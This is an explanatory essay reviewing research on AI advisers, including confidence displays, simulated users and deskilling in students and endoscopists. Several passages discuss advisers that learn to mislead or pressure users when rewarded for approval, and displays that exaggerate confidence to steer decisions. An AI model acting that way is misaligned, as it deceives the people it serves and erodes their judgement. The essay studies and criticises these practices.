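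The shopping task suits hindsight well because one fact settles whether a purchase was a mistake, and the buyer learns it at once. But only buyers learned whether a product met their requirement. An adviser could wrongly tell someone that no product was suitable, and that person would have no reason to complain. The equivalent error in medicine is talking a patient out of a useful test. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

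### What a reward for correctness leaves open

If rewarding approval causes the problem, rewarding correct answers should reduce it. Wen and colleagues tested this in an appendix by repeating the training with rewards for choosing the right answer or passing every official test. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading task, the explanations became unconvincing because the rewards didn't depend on them, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

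This experiment rewarded the model for its own accuracy, so it supports training for accuracy more directly than training on people's decisions. Better evidence for training on decisions comes from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' simulated listener and Shu and colleagues' hints, which both improved people's judgements. Neither study found that rewarding correct decisions taught the model to mislead. But both relied on a model of the user and on questions with known answers, and either can fail.

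When the answer isn't known, the developer has to substitute someone's opinion, so rewarding correctness starts to resemble rewarding approval. The radiology experiment used the average view of five specialists as its standard. An adviser trained on it would learn to lead radiologists to the specialists' view, even where the specialists habitually miss something. Automatic checks don't avoid the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as customers of an AI service agent, and compared their verdicts with those of a program that checked whether the final database was exactly as expected. People judged 70.6% of the tasks the program marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some customers may have missed real errors, but requiring an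 exact match also penalizes other valid solutions. Either score, used alone as a reward, would teach the agent something its developer didn't intend.

Average correctness can also rise while some people are harmed. If an adviser raises the accuracy of nine users in ten by four percentage points and lowers the tenth's by 20 points, the average rises by 1.6 points and the change counts as an improvement in training. The tenth user might be an expert who abandons good judgements because the advice is displayed forcefully, or someone who phrases questions in a way the adviser handles badly. A developer could refuse any change that makes an identifiable group worse off, but would have to measure each group separately.

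An average success rate can hide large differences between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent for online shopping completed 45.2% of the tasks that Americans brought to it, but the rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, it was 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group.

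### How well simulated users predict real ones

A developer who trains an adviser on how people respond almost always has to simulate those responses, so errors in the simulation become errors in the adviser. Most tests of such simulations since 2025 have found large errors.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reports the test most relevant to displayed confidence. In an earlier experiment, people read the opening of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. The table shows how often each relied on the answer to a question about law.

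| Wording of the answer | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 83.3% | 7.8% | 26.0% | 85.8% |
| Moderately confident | 49.6% | 5.2% | 15.0% | 87.8% |
| Doubtful | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

People responded strongly to the wording. If an adviser were trained with Phi as its user, hedging would hardly matter, and if it were trained with Qwen, almost nothing it wrote would be accepted. Larger models did better, but the best was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across all the subjects and wordings, compared with 27.2 for guessing the overall human average every time. All the models were open and are old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the error may have changed. Still, Wang and Hu conclude that such models can't replace measurements of human reliance.

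Newer and more capable models aren't reliably more lifelike. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real ones on the same 165 tasks. They scored similarity to real customers from 0 to 100, based on behaviour, task results and ratings. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely got angry. The service agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. Telling a simulator about these differences and asking it to behave more like a person made some features more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

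A simulator can look accurate on average but be wrong about which tasks are hard. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-4o, acting as the customer, had succeeded half of the time overall. Real Americans succeeded at a similar rate, 45.2%. But they succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An adviser trained on this simulator would be fitted more closely to speakers of Standard American English, whom it already serves better.

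Some simulated users also give in too easily. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them against agents that used 11 kinds of pressure, such as false urgency. On a measure where lower scores mean more resistance, Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 when it answered directly and 31.4 when it reasoned first. The paper's own simulator, trained to reason about its goals before replying, scored 4.5. If a developer rewards agreement and the simulated user gives in to pressure, the adviser will learn to apply pressure. But a simulated user that never gives in isn't realistic either. In Jones and colleagues' study, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time when they weren't told the right answers.

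Fitting the simulator to real users' messages seems to help, though the evidence conflicts. Participants in Suh and colleagues' study preferred the assistant trained this way. On a benchmark of real users' requests, that assistant beat its untrained version 68% of the time when the fitted simulator had 7 or 14 billion parameters, and 75% of the time when it had 32 billion. Making a role-playing simulator larger brought no clear gain. But Suh and colleagues' recipe follows that of an earlier simulator, UserLM-8B, which scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low score to its trouble following each customer's complicated role instructions, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise describes fitted simulators as better at copying people but harder to steer. The same simulator can therefore be good for training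 an assistant in open conversation and poor at playing a customer with a particular problem, so a developer has to test it on the job it will be used for.

An easy but partial check is to test an adviser with simulated users it wasn't trained with. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when paired with a fitted one, while the assistant trained with the fitted simulator also did well with the others. An adviser that succeeds only with the simulated user it trained with has probably learned that user's quirks. But agreement between simulators doesn't prove that people will respond the same way, because the simulators may share faults.

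### Users who learn what the numbers mean

Even a perfect model of today's users can be wrong about next month's, because people learn. The earlier user is right 60% of the time alone and follows advice only when its confidence is at least 85%. If an adviser shows 90% whenever its true chance of being right is 70%, this user will follow it and gain ten percentage points of accuracy. Once they learn to read "90%" as 70%, they will stop following it and the gain will disappear, even though the displayed numbers are still as informative, because each has a single meaning.

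Exaggeration does more damage when it gives the same displayed confidence to cases that differ in reliability, because users can't learn to correct for it from experience. Suppose half of the advice is 70% reliable, half is 90% reliable, and the adviser shows 95% for all of it. A user who is right 80% of the time alone could reach 85% by following only the more reliable half. With the same number shown for every case, they can learn that "95%" means 80% on average, but not which half a particular case belongs to. They are therefore right 80% of the time whether or not they follow the advice.

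*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) measured how fast people adapt to an AI's confidence. The study showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Both colours had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant.

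| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, which took only a few minutes, people did as well with an overconfident AI as with a standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed confidence scale was the only one many people failed to learn to use.

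The researchers describe the learning with a formula that mirrors the one for exaggerating a display. If c is the displayed confidence and v is how reliable the user thinks the AI is, then

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the user's general trust and w is their sensitivity to the number. After each trial, both change in proportion to the user's error. Showing 70% as 90% adds 1.35 to the log-odds. A user who takes the display at face value (b = 0, w = 1) expects the AI to be right 90% of the time, but it is right 70% of the time, so their errors are negative on average. The user can undo the exaggeration exactly by lowering b to −1.35.

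Learning was easy in this experiment because feedback came at once and the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. In a study by Jones and colleagues, when participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so a good record gave the helpful assistant no advantage. Trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

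*Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that when people knew how accurate human advisers had been, confidence helped accurate advisers but hurt the credibility of those who were often wrong. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying for the record of an adviser who sounded confident. If AI advice works the same way, exaggerated confidence depends on users not checking the adviser's record and also discourages them from checking it.

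So exaggeration lasts longest where users can't discover it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave their participants no feedback and acknowledge that they left out user adaptation. In Agarwal and colleagues' calculations for fact-checkers, adaptation turned the gain from exaggeration into a small loss. A developer who keeps exaggerating more to stay ahead of users will soon reach the end of the scale. And if a later version stops exaggerating, users who have learned to discount its numbers will rely on it too little until they readjust.

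### Whether an exaggerated display is dishonest

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their display can mislead users, and they present the method as a reason to study how people use advice, not as something to deploy. James Zou, the senior author, went further in Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), arguing that "we should train AI to directly optimize for downstream human performance". He acknowledged that an overconfident model could lead someone into a mistake, but replied that such errors are inevitable when a fallible person makes the final decision, and that calibrated advice can't prevent them either if people ignore it.

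The best defence of displaying an adjusted probability is that it is a nudge. People are bad at interpreting probabilities, so a person who sees "70%" may act as if it meant 60%, and showing a higher number brings their belief closer to the truth. On this view, honesty depends on what the listener ends up believing, so a literally true number that reliably leaves people with a false belief is the less honest choice. Band and colleagues' surrogate reader rests on a similar idea, since it rewards a text for the forecasts readers draw from it.

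This defence works only if we know the bias of the particular person reading the display. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the average starting values of b and w were 0.60 and 0.69, so a typical participant would have read "70%" as about 77%. Exaggerating the number would make that person's error worse. The task was different from Vodrahalli and colleagues', and people varied widely. Because of that variation, a display that corrects the average reader gives a false belief to everyone who reads the number literally.

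It also matters whether the method still works once users know about it. A default option on a form may still work after someone points it out, but an exaggerated 90% would not, because a user who knows it means 70% will read it as 70%. The benefit depends on the user not knowing, so it is hard to say they agreed to it. A user could consent in general terms, for example by choosing a setting that adjusts confidence to how people tend to respond, but the more precisely the developer describes the adjustment, the less effect it will have. Combining cases under one honest average, or fitting calibrated numbers to the user's own confidence, avoids this problem because the displayed number is still true after the user learns how the developer chose it.

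The rules that leading developers publish for their models discourage exaggeration. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It treats honesty as a nearly absolute rule and prohibits both lies and false impressions created by selective emphasis or framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set a default that the model should not mislead the user, and say that it should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. Under both documents, a model shouldn't sound nearly certain when its answer is 70% likely to be right and someone is about to act on it.

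The constitution's rule on calibration compares what the model conveys with what it believes, which is Murphy's consistency. The Model Spec's rule looks at the effect on the user's behaviour. This is closer to the concern for people's decisions, but the rule uses that effect to decide when to mention doubt, not how much to distort it. The Model Spec also forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. The constitution asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and adds a test of disclosure: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. An exaggerated display of confidence or doubt fails that test even when it helps the person decide.

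However, both documents govern the model, and a company can change the model's number before users see it. Claude or ChatGPT could report 70% and the software around it could show 90% without the model breaking any rule. Whoever designs the display has to decide whether to hold the display to the same standard.

An honest display could often achieve the same thing without teaching users anything they would later have to unlearn. An adviser could show its own record on similar questions next to the record of people who answered without help. A user who is right 60% of the time would see that advice that is right 70% of the time is worth following, while someone with good reason to think they are right 80% of the time would keep their own answer.

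## Performance with the AI present and skill without it

Learning what an AI's numbers mean may also change how a user judges cases alone. Most of the experiments described so far measured decisions that people made while they could see the advice. A developer could instead measure how well the same people judge once the AI is gone. The best display for improving decisions made with the AI may be a poor one for improving later decisions made without it, and the reverse may also be true.

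### Learning caution from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tests this with the blood-cell classifier that is right about 94% of the time but gives probabilities much too close to 50%. Hegeman and colleagues recruited 300 novices online. Participants studied 40 labelled cells, then gave the probability that each of 100 cells was immature, and learned the right answer after each one. After each of the next 100 judgements, they saw the AI's prediction instead of the right answer. In the last phase they saw neither, and their chance of winning a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score.

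The groups differed only in what they saw in the middle phase. One group of 100 saw the classifier's original, cautious probabilities. Another saw the recalibrated ones, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four in five cells. The third saw only the AI's verdict on each cell. The table compares the first phase with the last. Calibration error is the reliability term of the Brier score.

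| Display in the middle phase | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy before | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70.3% | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | About the same | 69.2% | 3.0 points |
| Verdict only | 0.067 | About the same | 67.3% | 2.6 points |

Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Accuracy rose a little in every group, with no clear difference between displays. Judging by the average reliability and resolution, the Brier score of the group with the cautious display fell from about 0.255 to about 0.22. Answering 50% for every cell would have scored 0.25, slightly better than these novices did at the start.

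Their main fault was over-extremity, which means stating probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than their ability justified. Hegeman and colleagues measured it with a curve that relates the stated probability x to q, the frequency with which such cells really were immature:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α · ln(x/(1 − x)) + β

A perfectly calibrated person has α = 1 and β = 0. A person with α below 1 gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, and β measures any lean towards one answer. At the start, the average α was about 0.29 in all three groups. Ignoring β, which was small, cells that a person with this α rated 90% likely to be immature were immature only about 65% of the time. After the cautious display, the average α was 0.55, and cells rated 90% likely to be immature were immature about 77% of the time. In the other two groups, α hardly changed.

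People could have achieved this in two ways. Suppose someone states 90% for every answer they favour and is right 70% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.25. If they learn general caution and state 70% every time, their score improves to 0.21. If they also learn which cells are hard, they might state 80% on the easier half and 60% on the harder half, and be right at those rates. Their resolution then improves as well, and their score falls to 0.20.

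To find out which had happened, Hegeman and colleagues corrected everyone's probabilities with the fitted curve. This correction cancels any general change in caution, so if the corrected probabilities are more spread out after the AI than before, the person has learned to tell cells apart better. The spread grew only slightly, and about as much among people who had seen bare verdicts, which contain no information about difficulty. So people seem to have learned to be more cautious in general. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers judged the result from graphs without a statistical test.

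A calibrated display probably failed because it was much like showing people the right answers. When a model is right 94% of the time, its calibrated probabilities are mostly near 0% or 100%, and earlier studies had found that simply telling people the right answers doesn't improve their calibration. The cautious probabilities showed novices a degree of doubt closer to what their own performance warranted.

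The researchers assigned the displays at random, so there is good evidence that the displays caused the difference in calibration. But the experiment tested only one kind of image judgement in a single session, so it's unclear whether the caution lasts until the next day or carries over to other decisions. Underconfident experts might also need to learn to be more confident instead.

### Borrowing the AI's confidence

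The same tendency to copy an AI's confidence can do harm when the AI is well calibrated. In the income experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was right on 80% of its cases and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants working alone were right only 64% of the time. As their confidence moved towards the AI's, most participants became confident at a level further from their own accuracy.

While the AI was present, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. In this group, the people whose confidence was closest to the AI's were the worst calibrated. Moving toward the AI's confidence helped the 25 participants who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, because it lowered their confidence. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 while people worked with the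 AI and to 0.03 after it was removed.

This happened even to participants who didn't use the advice. Li and colleagues found no detectable difference between people who received the AI's advice, people whose answers were combined with the AI's by a rule, and people who only watched it decide. Among those who received advice, people with worse calibration tended to reject more correct advice and give less accurate final answers, so a habit picked up from the AI may also hurt decisions made with it. But everyone in the experiment saw the AI, so part of the change could have come from doing 120 similar tasks.

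Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people made better decisions with an AI when it exaggerated its confidence. In the study by Hegeman and colleagues, understated AI confidence improved people's judgement afterwards. These findings are compatible because people can be persuaded by high stated confidence to follow advice that is better than their own judgement, but may stay just as confident once they no longer have that advice.

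Neither experiment measured both results, so the conflict is inferred from different tasks and different people. A developer could avoid it by showing a calibrated probability at work and a more cautious one in practice sessions. Hegeman and colleagues recommend keeping the two separate, telling users about any adjustment, and leaving the calibrated probability available. Their participants learned from the AI's cautious numbers even though they knew it was about 94% accurate, which suggests that people might still learn from such numbers after being told about the adjustment. But the participants weren't told that the numbers understated the AI's accuracy, so this still needs to be tested.

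### When to accept a worse decision today

Teaching can also require an adviser to give less help at first. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) study an algorithm that chooses which medical test results a doctor sees. The doctor then estimates the patient's risk from a weighted sum of those results. The algorithm has the right weights, but the doctor uses their own.

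If a test's true weight is a and the doctor's is h, using the test adds (a − h)² to the average squared error. Leaving it out adds a², because the doctor misses its information. This assumes that the results are independent and on a common scale. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error from using it | Error from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
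| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should show tests 2 and 3 and hide test 1. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so badly that they do better without it. Hiding it gives a total error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if the doctor uses all three tests.

Now suppose that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm shows all three tests from the start, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. If it keeps hiding test 1, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. After three patients, the total error is 0.2725 with test 1 hidden and 0.2525 with all three tests shown. The gap keeps growing because the doctor never uses test 1 and so never learns its weight.

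The right choice depends on how much the developer values later patients. Let each patient count δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Showing test 1 costs 0.25 once, while hiding it costs 0.09 per patient, which adds up to 0.09/(1 − δ). Teaching is therefore worthwhile when

0.25 < 0.09/(1 − δ)

or when δ is above 0.64. If the doctor instead closes only half of the remaining gap with each use, δ has to be above about 0.70. Noti and colleagues prove that this pattern is general: a more patient algorithm, or a faster learner, favours more informative tests. They also prove that the algorithm can do as well as possible by picking one set of tests at the start and keeping to it, so it never needs to begin with easy tests and introduce the hard ones later.

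Training an adviser on the decisions people make today is like setting δ to zero. The adviser would hide test 1 from every patient's doctor, and each decision, viewed alone, would look right. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) similarly call current AI systems "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators" because developers optimize them for instant and complete answers.

The model has no human participants, and it assumes that a doctor who keeps using a test will eventually learn its true weight, but a doctor who never finds out whether the patient had an infection might not. The patients who receive worse decisions while the doctor learns are also different people from those who benefit later. Noti and colleagues accept that in an emergency it may be best to work with what the doctor already knows.

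### Students with and without a safeguard

The clearest evidence that AI help can reduce later skill comes from schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without computers or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

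The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books alone or with one of two tutors built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not the answer. Each tutor's score below is the average for students without AI plus that tutor's estimated effect, both as reported in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

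| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. A developer who measured only practice would have concluded that it helped. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores, so the safeguard prevented the harm but did not measurably improve learning.

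The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and its answers were right only 51% of the time. But its logical errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause was students using the AI as a crutch, rather than learning its mistakes. Comparing the two tutors isn't enough to establish this, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them from students.

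Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A developer who rewarded either tutor based on its students' opinions would therefore have missed the effect on learning.

Because the researchers assigned classes at random, they could conclude that access to GPT Base caused the lower exam scores. The exam came directly after the practice, so it can't show what happens over years. It also measured how much students gained from a lesson, not whether they lost a skill they already had. In an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), study co-author Alp Sungu described the safeguards as "fairly simple prompt engineering" and called for work on long-term effects.

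Later evidence is more favourable to AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Only access to AI was randomised, so students who chose to use it as a tutor may also have differed in motivation. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which a purpose-built AI tutor did better than active-learning classes in university physics. So the effect on skill seems to depend heavily on whether the student or the AI does the thinking.

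### Endoscopists after exposure to AI

Experienced professionals may lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare those done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

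The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One possible explanation comes from an eye-tracking study, in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the software was on.

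This design can show that unaided detection fell after the AI was introduced, but not that the AI caused the fall. The later group of patients included fewer women, and adjusting for known differences between the groups may not remove the effects of unknown ones. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes could also have contributed.

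*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates in the table aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
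|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were about as good without it as they had been at the start. The experienced group showed no significant change at any point. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, and five did better.

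Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on their other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. But the Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp extends down to 0.76 times the original odds, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The three phases also always came in the same order, so the beginners' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

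A longer study from Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), also found no decline. It followed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to a February 2026 *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*. The same doctors were using AI in other rooms, so these results count against the explanation for the difference between Norway and Poland. But the study had no group of doctors who never used the AI, so the researchers can't tell how much these doctors' unaided work would have improved without it.

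In *Reply to Henry and East*, also from February 2026, the Japanese team suggests that doctors may have carried over skills learned with the AI, but says that the existing studies differ too much for definitive conclusions. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) also report some evidence that skills carry over in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a Polish study of only six endoscopists. In that study, doctors who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the study by Budzyń and colleagues and the Norwegian one, says in Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the loss of skill, and that there is no established solution to it.

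A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then measure everyone's skill without it. The colonoscopy evidence so far shows that a loss of skill is possible, but not that it is usual.

### If the AI is always available

A developer could reply that unaided skill matters little if people will always have the AI. Working alone, Hegeman and colleagues' best-taught novices were right about 74% of the time, while anyone who copied the classifier would have been right 94% of the time. The students in Turkey took their exam without a tool that they might have for the rest of their lives.

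Arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose doctors using one adviser are right 95% of the time with it and 70% without it. With a second adviser, designed to preserve their skill, they are right 93% of the time with it and 80% without it. The first adviser gives better results on average unless the AI is unavailable in more than one case in six. If it is unavailable 1% of the time, the doctors average 94.8% with the first adviser and 92.9% with the second.

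An average of this kind gives every mistake the same weight, which is wrong when an outage comes at a dangerous moment. A pilot may rarely need to fly by hand, but a mistake then can kill everyone on board. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they would keep the skills they need when it fails. Similarly, a hospital could have its doctors read some cases without AI, to give them practice and to check whether their skill is slipping.

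Novel cases are harder to plan for than outages. When a new disease appears or a hospital buys a different scanner, the AI may keep giving confident answers that are no longer reliable. The software is still running, so the doctor gets no signal to take over. The doctor has to notice the errors without the AI's help, and one who has only confirmed its findings may not recognize that something is wrong.

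The reply is weakest when the person's job is to check the AI, because then they need their own skill on every case. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a doctor catches 60% of its mistakes without ever overruling a right answer. Together they are right 98% of the time. If years of relying on the AI mean the doctor catches only 20% of its mistakes, they are right 96% of the time, even though the AI is always available. Reduced effort can have the same effect, but the doctor can start checking carefully again, whereas a lost skill has to be relearned.

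Other arrangements depend on people's unaided judgement. Under the tiebreaker rule, people judge cases without seeing the AI's answer, so the rule becomes less accurate if they can no longer do this well. Developers need independent experts to label training data and to test whether a new model is better than the last. If those experts learned their trade by copying an earlier model, they may share its mistakes, and the test won't reveal them.

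Skill without the AI matters less for tasks where the AI makes very few mistakes, people can't catch the ones it does make, and a failure does little harm. Someone who uses an AI to sort holiday photographs loses nothing important by forgetting how to do it alone. But a medical student learning to read scans will spend years checking an AI's work, so a developer should measure what that student can do without it.
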